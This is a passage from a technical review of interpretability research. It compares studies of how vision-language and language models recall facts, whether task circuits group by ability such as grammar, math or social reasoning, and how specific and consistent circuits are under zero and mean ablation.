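Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 vision-language models on factual questions, keeping only questions where the model had correctly identified the subject of the image. Eleven models recalled fewer facts from an image than they, or the language models they were built from, recalled from a name. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model.

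Language models recall facts about a named object partly through MLP blocks in early layers, which act on the words of the name. Venhoff and colleagues found that three LLaVA models did not use these early blocks when the object was shown in an image. A classifier couldn't reliably identify the object from the models' activations until the middle or late layers, after the blocks that could have retrieved the fact. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, represented the object early and used similar layers for images and names.

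Both studies included the same Gemma model, but Venhoff and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP blocks, whereas Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons. This difference could explain why the Gemma finding seems to conflict with the near-zero overlap in Nikankin and colleagues' data parts. An image and a name could both depend on the same MLP block but use different neurons inside it.

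They also tested the LLaVA models on questions that the original language model answered correctly and the vision-language model did not. Copying the outputs of early MLP blocks from the original model, at positions chosen to help the most, corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

This supports their explanation that LLaVA models fail to use the early blocks, and it makes back-patching look less generally useful. But the comparison put back-patching at some disadvantage. Even at random positions, the copied outputs carried information from a model that could answer the question. Venhoff and colleagues also used one fixed range of layers per model instead of searching for the best one. Factual recall was already among the tasks where back-patching helped least in Nikankin and colleagues' study.

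Asking a model to reason in writing is a simpler way around the problem, because the model can name the object first. Pixtral-12B's accuracy rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its original language model reached with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't improve, partly because its written answers became less orderly.

### Does the image change, or does the text catch up?

Similarity between an image and a text could rise through the layers even if the image's representation hardly changed. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with text representations from every layer, not just the layer the image tokens came from. In nine models they built from existing vision encoders and language models, image tokens at the input were often most similar to text from the middle layers, commonly layer 8 or 16. Six existing models showed the same pattern.

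This makes sense because the vision encoder has already processed the image, while the text begins as separate words that the language model must put in context. The increase that Nikankin and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from the text reaching a similar stage of processing in later layers. If so, an early image representation may be as meaningful as a late one, but in a form that the early layers don't use well because they normally receive less processed text. Krojer and colleagues didn't test how these similarities affect the models' answers, so their results can't show whether this mismatch causes the lower accuracy.

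In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) report a small intervention study of PaliGemma-3B. Replacing the image's late activations with early ones hardly changed the model's output, while doing the same to the text changed it drastically. They conclude that the image's representation stays mostly the same until the model uses it near the end. But this replacement would also have little effect if the model had already copied the image information it needed to other positions.

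The layers where image and text representations mix differ between models. *Through the LENS* (2026) looks for small regions of a model's activations that contain both. In LLaVA, these mixed regions became more common with depth, from none at layer 8 to 5.7% of all regions at layer 29. In a second model, they were most common at layer 9 and much rarer later.

The order of the prompt also matters, because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model can't adjust its processing of an image to a question that comes afterwards. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found that when the question came first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B added a marker to their representations of the objects it was about. Adding this marker to a blue cross, for example, could make Qwen2.5-VL count the cross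 as a green shape.

The same kind of marker often worked across different questions, and markers found with simple colored shapes also worked on photographs. When Song and colleagues stopped the model from updating the relevant object's representation in later layers, it became less confident in the right answer. In these prompts, the components that process the image already help answer the question. A data part found when the question comes before the image might therefore differ from the ones Nikankin and colleagues found, even for the same image and task.

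## Do circuits group by the kind of ability a task needs?

Choosing a plural verb and forming the plural of a made-up word are different tasks, but both depend on grammar. If a language model had parts devoted to grammar, the circuits for these two tasks would share more with each other than with a circuit for arithmetic. Researchers could then describe a model by a few broad abilities instead of many separate tasks.

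The idea comes from brain research. In brain scans, certain regions, called the language network, respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They respond to both grammar and word meaning, whether people read or listen. Other regions handle arithmetic, computer code and reasoning about what other people think. Some people who have lost most of their grammar through brain damage can still do complicated arithmetic. Some neuroscientists don't accept such a sharp division, partly because much of the evidence comes from scans that are too slow to follow rapid changes in brain activity.

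Hanna and colleagues took their version of the hypothesis from a 2024 paper by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others, which distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word formation and word meanings. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which may take reasoning, factual knowledge or an understanding of other people. Models at the time were much better at formal tasks than functional ones, and Mahowald and colleagues suggested that giving models separate parts for the two kinds of competence might help.

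### Grammar against reasoning and knowledge

Hanna and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in models not designed to have it. Their formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, matching "he" or "she" to a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category (Hypernymy), and giving the invented word "trult" its singular or plural form. Their functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, tracking which box holds which object, Greater-Than, and matching countries with their capitals in both directions.

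If models had something like a language network, circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks. The table shows the median overlap between edge-level circuits that are at least 85% faithful.

| Pair of tasks | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
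| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Overlap barely distinguishes formal circuits from functional ones. The two kinds share little with each other, as the hypothesis predicts, but formal circuits also share little with other formal circuits. An IoU of 0.15 is not as low as it looks, because the edge IoU may be only 0.3 to 0.4 even for quite similar tasks. It was 0.43 for the two directions of the capitals task, which need nearly the same knowledge.

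The circuits form smaller groups that mix tasks from both sides of the division. IOI, Colored Objects and box tracking, which have an average IoU of 0.27, all involve keeping track of a described situation. A clustering algorithm that repeatedly joins the most similar tasks grouped agreement, "never" or "ever", and made-up plurals, then added Greater-Than. It put Hypernymy with the situation-tracking tasks. Hypernymy may have been in the wrong category, since knowing that roses are flowers is arguably knowledge about the world. Greater-Than is harder to explain this way, since comparing years clearly isn't grammar.

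The functional tasks were all in English, so some of their circuits' overlap with the formal tasks' circuits might come from processing English. To check, Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks with almost no language. Greater-Than became "1842 < 18", and Colored Objects became a list such as "orange textbook, red puzzle, purple cup; textbook:". In Llama-3 8B, the overlap with formal tasks stayed low but above zero. In an earlier version of the study, they had found an average IoU of 0.09 between the formal tasks and two tasks without sentences (symbolic arithmetic and repeating a random token). So the small overlap between grammar and reasoning doesn't seem to come from posing both in English.

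General-purpose parts, such as the MLP blocks that every circuit contained, are another possible source of overlap. Of the edges common to all the circuits, 69% ran from one MLP block to another. These edges were spread over the model's full depth, so they aren't just an early stage that processes the input. Leaving out the edges common to all the circuits cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

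The edges common to all circuits can't exceed the size of the smallest circuit, which averages 0.40% of the model. The largest circuit averages 4.75%, so halving it must have meant removing many other edges too, perhaps all the connections between MLP blocks. Since the circuits still overlapped almost as much in the remaining edges, the overlap isn't confined to the shared MLP blocks.

Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. Formal circuits hardly worked on functional tasks, and vice versa, and the clustering algorithm put all five formal tasks in one group. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components, or of the individual numbers in each component's output. But scores were low even within groups, so a typical formal circuit is nowhere near able to do another formal task by itself.

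### Four kinds of ability in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, argue that "functional" is too broad a category, because the brain uses different networks for different kinds of reasoning. They divided 46 tasks into four domains to match four brain networks. The domains were language; math, logic and code; physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks; and social reasoning, such as how people feel after winning or losing. The last three would all count as functional in the earlier study.

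They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each task they used pairs of prompts such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", keeping only those the model answered correctly. They then used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the end of the prompt, and kept the 0.1% that contributed most to the right answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

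The table shows the average overlap between tasks, measured as IoU, and the accuracy lost on one task when the researchers ablated another task's neurons.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on tasks in same domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Math, logic and code | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
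| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons at an IoU of 12.9% and about 6% at an IoU of 3.0%. Random sets this small would have an IoU of only 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance. A clustering algorithm given no information about the domains recovered the researchers' four groups quite well, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

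Math, logic and code strongly influence the overall averages because their 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains, while the other domains have only eight or nine tasks each. If each domain counted equally, the overlap within domains would be 11.4% and the accuracy loss 19.1 points. The contrast would remain but weaken. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

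The size of these losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues gave the chosen neurons the values they would have on the other prompt in the pair, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. When they instead set the neurons to zero or to an average in Qwen2.5-32B, the losses within domains were only 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the rest of the model could evidently still mostly do the tasks.

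Swapping values tests only neurons whose values differ between the two prompts, so it could have missed neurons that tasks in every domain require. Setting neurons to zero would reveal such a need, but in Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.5 points on other language tasks.

### Could the wording explain the groups?

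Tasks that need the same ability often use similar words and have similar answers, so their circuits might group by topic or type of answer instead of by ability. For example, physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials, while social reasoning tasks mention people and feelings. A neuron that promotes numbers at the end of a prompt could be important for many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic.

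Han and colleagues tested whether they could recover the four domains from the prompts alone. Grouping tasks by shared words gave an agreement of 0.12 with the domains, and two more sophisticated measures of meaning gave 0.36 and 0.39, all well below the 0.78 for neurons. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity was used. But the difference was much smaller after accounting for the meaning of whole sentences (0.14 standard deviations) than after accounting for the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Some of the grouping therefore seems to follow what the prompts are about.

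As another control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% to 9% in the other domains. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, on the borderline of statistical significance. They conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can reason, so the prompts alone can't be producing it.

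This control has two weaknesses. First, GPT-2 failed mostly because it preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. If the difference between the prompts has little effect on the answer, the attribution scores may be mostly noise. Second, the 0.1% cut-off leaves only about 37 neurons per task in such a small model. A model that understands the prompts better might group them by topic even if it used no separate neurons for reasoning.

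Prompt format is a further problem. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a new case, so both tasks use it in 21 of the 36 pairs in that domain. Three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If tasks about floating objects and tasks about feelings overlapped more when both used this format, the template would be responsible for part of the overlap. Comparing only physical reasoning tasks with different templates would give a fairer estimate of how much the shared ability contributes.

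Other choices in the study may make the domains look less separate than they are. In three of the logic tasks, the two prompts differ only in whether they ask which statement is right or which is wrong. Two physical reasoning tasks use similar reversals, with one asking which object is easier or harder to stack and the other asking which should go at the top or bottom of a bag. Patching these prompts finds some neurons that respond to the reversed question. Logic and physical reasoning could share those neurons even if they have nothing else in common.

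### Arithmetic and grammar with controlled prompts

Kisako and colleagues dealt with wording more directly by varying it separately from the ability a task needs. They compared edge circuits for arithmetic and linguistic tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for the same calculation in digits or in words. Others used the same expression, such as "2 * 1 + 3", but asked the model to write it in words instead of calculating it.

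Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks. It was relatively high between sums in digits and sums in words, and between converting an expression into words and converting it back. Sums and conversions overlapped much less, even though they could use the same expressions. The table gives the cross-task faithfulness for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of edges in each circuit. The scores are not divided by the score of the task's own circuit.

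| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out | Verb agreement | "He" or "she" | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
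| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Changing the vocabulary made little difference, so shared vocabulary can't explain these results. The circuit for sums written in words did as well on sums written in digits as the circuit found for digits, even though the questions and answers used different tokens. The circuit for sums written in digits also reached 0.80 on word problems in ordinary English, although the model solved only 37% of those problems.

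The effect of the instruction is less clear. The circuit for writing out an expression reached 0.48 on sums in digits, not far below the 0.60 that task's own circuit reached. Kisako and colleagues suspect that extra edges in the fixed-size circuit helped.

Extra edges could also explain an asymmetry in the table. Arithmetic circuits are almost useless for the linguistic tasks, but the three linguistic circuits reach 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in digits. Their average on those sums (0.25) is close to their average on each other's tasks (0.27), which isn't what one would expect if language and arithmetic were separate abilities. The difference is larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where the averages are 0.25 and 0.51. In the models that Hanna and colleagues tested, a verb agreement circuit needed only 0.71% of the edges to be 85% faithful, so a circuit with 2.5% has plenty of room for general-purpose parts.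 Arithmetic and language separated more clearly when Kisako and colleagues sized the circuits by faithfulness instead.

They also tested whether tasks with similar structure share circuit components. Calculating "6 + 2 * 5" requires multiplying 2 by 5 before adding, much as understanding "many students study" requires grouping "many" with "students". In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first. In another, it had to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences and the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the tasks' own circuits. The model doesn't appear to have one general circuit for working out which items belong together.

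These two tasks don't fit neatly into their own domains either. The circuit for deciding what to calculate first reached only 0.24 on sums in digits, although people need that step to do the sum. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may do arithmetic by combining many heuristics instead of working through an expression in order. The circuit for sentence structure reached 0.47 on writing out an expression, and the circuit for writing out an expression reached 0.45 on sentence structure. In both tasks, the answer begins with an item from the question, perhaps in another form, so the circuits may be similar because both select that item.

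Part of the problem is that they scored only the first token of each answer. To distinguish "2 * 5" from "6 * 2", a circuit just has to favor "2" over "6". The three linguistic circuits in the table scored 0.31 to 0.35 on this task, about as well as the circuit for sums in digits (0.36). Their scores fell when Kisako and colleagues evaluated the whole answer, which made arithmetic and language look more separate.

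### Why the amount of grouping differs

All three studies find that language and reasoning have at least partly separate circuits, though the evidence is stronger for some models and measures than for others. They differ more on how much circuits overlap for tasks of the same kind. Han and colleagues found more than four times as much overlap within domains as across them, while Hanna and colleagues found that formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks.

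The share of units in each circuit could account for much of this difference. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with different cut-offs:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

With 5% of the neurons, the ratio is about the same as for formal tasks (0.15 to 0.11). Edges and neurons aren't directly comparable, so the match may be a coincidence. But the trend shows that tasks group by ability mainly in their most important neurons and share the less important ones more widely. Chance explains little of the trend, since random sets with 5% of the neurons would have an IoU of only 2.6%.

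The studies also measured different things. The edge circuits had to be 85% faithful, but Han and colleagues did not test whether their much smaller selection, the top 0.1% of neurons, could do the task with the rest of the model corrupted. Their selection also leaves out attention heads, some of which serve many tasks. So within the same model, the most influential neurons might group clearly by ability while the complete circuits, which include more general parts, do not.

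Granularity probably matters too, since Li and Subramani's specificity gap was much larger for neurons than for components. Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between all tasks when they compared circuits of "neurons", but they used that word for the individual values in the components' outputs, not the neurons inside MLP blocks. Their circuits contained between 12% and 40% of these units, so they didn't test the same claim at the same scale.

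Han and colleagues also examined only the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Different abilities might share neurons earlier, while the model reads the question, and this method would not detect that overlap. An edge circuit can include effects from any position in the prompt.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Among the six larger models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them ranged from 3.5 to 5.9, with no clear trend by size. The ratio was 3.5 in both the 24-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, and 4.3 in the largest. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters could still be less organized, but testing this would require using the same method and tasks in both size ranges.

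The choice of tasks also affects the averages. Hanna and colleagues chose formal tasks that test quite different aspects of language. In the larger study, three of the eight language tasks test almost the same rule, matching "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun. The nine arithmetic tasks mostly vary the operation, the number of terms, and whether the sum is written in symbols or words. Such close variants raise the overlap within a domain without showing that the whole domain shares neurons.

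The functional group in the 2025 study combines factual recall, comparing numbers and tracking a situation. If these are different abilities, the group's low median overlap is unsurprising. The three situation-tracking tasks have an IoU of 0.27, which suggests that a finer division would have revealed more structure, though it would not explain why Greater-Than groups with the grammar tasks.

### Abilities and modules

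Even clear groups of tasks don't establish that a model has a module for each ability. In the strict sense, a module is a set of parts that every task of one kind needs and that is enough for all of them. Overlap between pairs of tasks can't show that such a set exists. Suppose each task in a domain shares 23% of its neurons with every other. Every pair could share the same neurons, forming a common core, or each pair could share different ones, leaving no neuron that all the tasks use.

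To tell these cases apart, researchers could find the neurons shared by all but one of a domain's tasks, then test whether the remaining task needs them. Han and colleagues came close to this in one demonstration, using neuron scores averaged over all the tasks in a domain. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model explained the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. We would expect this from separate modules, but it is a single example.

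Hanna and colleagues are more doubtful that language has its own module. The brain's language network responds in much the same way to grammar and word meaning, whereas the models' formal circuits share few edges with each other. Yet these circuits can partly do each other's tasks, which suggests that a model may have several ways to do the same task, so that no single set of parts is necessary. Hanna and colleagues propose that formal tasks use different combinations of mechanisms from a common pool. The results would also fit the simpler explanation that formal circuits share a few edges with large effects.

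The reason abilities separate at all is also uncertain. A brain can save energy by using only a small share of its neurons for each task, but a language model gains nothing in training from keeping neurons inactive. Han and colleagues infer that specialization can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that separate neurons keep computations from interfering with each other, both while the model runs and while training changes its weights. Their experiments don't test this explanation, because they compare models that have already been trained.

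For now, knowing which ability a task needs is more useful for predicting the side effects of an edit than for finding the task's circuit. Editing neurons that matter for one kind of arithmetic is more likely to disturb other math, logic or code than grammar. But two tasks in the same domain share on average only about a quarter of their most important neurons, so researchers who have found one task's neurons still need to find most of the other's.

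## Is a task's circuit specific to that task?

A useful circuit for a task should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks, and most of its parts should recur across prompts. Li and Subramani call these requirements specificity and consistency, and tested both on the same circuits.

### Six tasks and five models

The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, CopyColors, and the easy and hard sets of ARC. In CopyColors, the model reads a passage about colored objects and picks the letter of the right color from a list of options. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, also answered with a letter. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B.

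For every model and task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts, first with EAP-IG and then with relevance patching. In the main results, a prompt's circuit is the top 10% of units, and the task's circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then ablated the task's circuit on 200 new prompts.

They measured consistency as

reuse = average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

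If a prompt's circuit has 70 components and the task's circuit includes 60 of them, reuse on that prompt is 0.86. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit instead of another task's. The table shows the median reuse and the average gap, with units set either to zero or to their average values.

| Units | Method | Reuse | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
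| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Component reuse under EAP-IG still averages 38.5% when a task's circuit includes only components that appear on all 1,000 prompts. Neuron reuse is close to zero even when the threshold is lowered to 85% of prompts.

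### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, each of which is supposed to stand for a single concept, and got much the same result as with neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while component circuits had no gap. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The clearest advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, averaging 226 units, about a tenth as many as neuron circuits.

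The autoencoders left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept this remainder in place when they ablated features, so some of each task's mechanism may have survived in it.

The results for IOI suggest why fine-grained units recur so rarely. Ablating the 256 features that the IOI prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated each prompt's own top features, the right name became at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. One would expect this if "Matthew" and "Robert" have different features. A mover head could still copy both names in the same way, so low reuse of features doesn't rule out a common mechanism at a coarser level.

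Neuron circuits also differ greatly in size, which lowers their IoU and makes them look more separate than they are. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard half of ARC has about 173 neurons and the one for CopyColors has almost 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their IoU would be only about 0.025. On average, another task's circuit contains 63 of the 173 neurons in the hard ARC circuit, or 36%. The figure is between 33% and 37% in all five models. The easy half of ARC accounts for some of this overlap, but the overlap is still much larger than the near-zero IoU suggests.

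It is also unclear what the ARC circuits are specific to. The clean and corrupted prompts contain the same question and answers, with the answers in a different order. Any science knowledge the model uses is therefore largely the same on both, and attribution will mostly pick out units that track the position or letter of the right answer. Component circuits for CopyColors and ARC overlapped heavily under relevance patching, with IoUs of 0.46 to 0.86, and Li and Subramani point to the shared multiple-choice format as an explanation.

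### What does removing an MLP block test?

The component result has a more basic problem. MLP blocks are much larger than attention heads, and attribution tends to rank them higher. Going by the published sizes, the EAP-IG circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain between 19 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Ablating any of these circuits removes most of the processing that the model does at each position, so we would expect the choice of circuit to make little difference. In one of the Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and logical expressions are identical, so ablating one has the same effect as ablating the other.

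The same MLP blocks also explain much of the consistency across prompts. The top 10% is 24 components, and the blocks almost always outrank the heads, so the same components will appear on nearly every prompt whether or not the model works the same way each time.

Relevance patching's circuits contain about a third of the MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, where the specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the two Llama models and Qwen3, its circuits contain two thirds or more of the blocks on average, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. This pattern fits the idea that component circuits become more specific when they leave out most of the MLP blocks, but model family could explain it instead.

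Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a matched random set from outside it, to control for the effect of removing so much of the model. This works well for neurons because there are hundreds of thousands to choose from. Ablating a neuron circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set did, by about half of baseline accuracy, so the number of neurons removed does not explain the whole drop.

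For many component circuits, no such control exists. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains all but two of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the one in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28. Any control drawn from the remaining components would remove fewer MLP blocks than the circuit does, and would probably do less damage for that reason alone. The reported evidence that these circuits are necessary is therefore weak evidence that attribution found the right components. Even a perfect control of this kind would show only that a circuit matters, not that it matters more for its own task than for others.

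### What mean ablation settles

Mean ablation gave very similar results to zero ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for component circuits. The lack of specificity therefore doesn't depend on using zero ablation.

Mean ablation even rules out one explanation, which involves the marker at the start of the text. Attention heads that aren't contributing often attend mostly to this marker. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced this behavior in LLaMA3 8B to the first MLP block, which normally makes the marker's vector about a hundred times as long as those of other tokens. Removing the block's output at that one token reduced the proportion of heads that relied on the marker from 85% or more in most layers to zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the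 behavior to one early layer and finds that eliminating it altogether makes models worse.

Zeroing that block could therefore harm every task without removing anything that a particular task uses. Mean ablation leaves attention to the marker intact. Later words can't affect the marker's activations, so they are the same on every prompt and replacing them with their average changes nothing. With mean ablation, the specificity gaps in the Gemma and Llama models still averaged only 1.4 to 2.9 points for EAP-IG, so disrupted attention to the marker can't be the main reason they were small.

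Finding a circuit and ablating it also involve different token positions. Attribution ignores the marker because the clean and corrupted prompts don't differ there, so an MLP block enters a circuit because of what it does at other positions. Zero ablation then removes the block's output at every position, including the marker. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) shows how much position can matter in Gemma-4, a model that also processes images. Zeroing the MLP blocks in layers 19 to 21 at text tokens made the model worse at predicting each of the 80 test answers and roughly doubled its average prediction error. Zeroing the same blocks at image tokens raised the error by only about 7%.

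Replacing a component's output with its average can also do harm beyond removing information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting information that the model needs and inserting a value that gives later components false information. To reduce the second effect, they searched for the constant value that did the least harm. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, this value did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. About two thirds of the harm from mean ablation therefore came from the false information, at least for a typical component ablated by itself.

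Replacing a component's output with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) examines the last MLP block in Mistral using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Skipping the block raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the average raised it by 4.51.

A fairer test of specificity would replace each component's activation with its activation from the paired corrupted prompt. In an addition task, for instance, the input would still be a sum, but the new activations would carry information about the wrong numbers. Li and Subramani mention this option but didn't use it in their main comparison.

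### Parts that only one circuit contains

If the MLP blocks shared by every circuit hide more task-specific components, removing only the components exclusive to one task should reveal them. Li and Subramani did this for each pair of tasks, using the stricter circuits whose components appear on every prompt.

The exclusive part of the addition circuit was clearly specific to addition. Ablating it removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive part harmed other tasks at least about as much as the circuit's own task. For IOI, CopyColors and logical expressions, ablating the exclusive part did little more damage than ablating a random set of components.

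Li and Subramani suggest that exclusive components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant parts that can't do the task alone. The exception, addition, is harder to interpret. It may really have more dedicated components, but it is also the only one of the six tasks where the model can't pick its answer from a few words or letters. A slightly damaged model could still guess the right letter on ARC but would rarely guess the sum of two numbers.

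Other studies have found attention heads that are more specific to one task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studies a small model as it trains on both ordinary text and an artificial test task. Removing four heads from the first layer lowered accuracy on the task from 98% to 40%, while the model's prediction error on ordinary text rose only from 3.47 to 3.57, which shows directly that the model still worked. Removing four other heads from the same layer had almost no effect on the task. But a task added during training may be more likely to get its own heads than one the model learns from ordinary text.

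In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removing five heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on Greater-Than by 68.6 percentage points. None of the control ablations, including removing the model's induction heads, lowered it by as much as one point. Yet one of the five was an induction head, and another mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Heads of a general type can therefore belong to a group whose removal lowers accuracy on one task far more than the control ablations do. The same method didn't find such a group in two other models. In OLMo 1B, no ablation had much effect on accuracy, and in a third model, the heads that attend to the previous token mattered more than those selected for Greater-Than.

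### Three reasons for overlap

Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, although MLP blocks make up only 4% of the model's components. One head, in layer 4, gives 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker. Another, in layer 15, attends to whatever the task is about, including the words "true" and "false" in logical expressions. The third splits its attention between the marker and the prompt, and favors the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. These results come from 16 prompts per task and show where the heads attend, but not what they copy.

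There are at least three reasons why circuits for unrelated tasks might share components like these. The first is that the model needs some components to process almost any text. Early layers are good candidates. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies Falcon-H1, which combines attention with components that carry a running summary of the text. Removing the summary components from the first third of the layers lowered accuracy by 60% on the hard half of ARC and by 55% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Removing them from the last third lowered accuracy by only 8% and 5%. Removing attention from the middle third reduced the score on grade-school math problems to zero, which could be a more task-specific effect.

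The second reason is that one component can contain several unrelated mechanisms. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, enough to hold several. The difference between component and neuron circuits is good evidence that components do contain unrelated mechanisms, but this doesn't explain all the sharing. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks by between 26% and 31%.

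Third, the sharing may be useful. A model that can retrieve or copy information in many contexts has less to learn for each new task, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this reuse may help models generalize. The heads that represent the task in words in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* are a plausible example, since the model's performance depends on how strongly they are active.

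These explanations make different predictions. If the shared components are general infrastructure, removing them should make the model worse at ordinary text, not just at the tasks in the study. If a component contains several mechanisms, researchers should be able to disable one and leave the others working. If tasks reuse one mechanism, inserting its input from one task into another should have a predictable effect. The six-task study mainly tests the second prediction, and only for MLP blocks, since attention heads have no neurons to separate.

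### Does a shared head still suggest a shared algorithm?

A high IoU between the component circuits for two tasks is not enough to establish that a model solves them with the same algorithm, although many researchers have taken overlap as a sign that it does. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between the component circuits for addition and science questions, which have little in common. Overlap is evidence of a shared algorithm only if it is clearly higher than the overlap with unrelated tasks in the same model.

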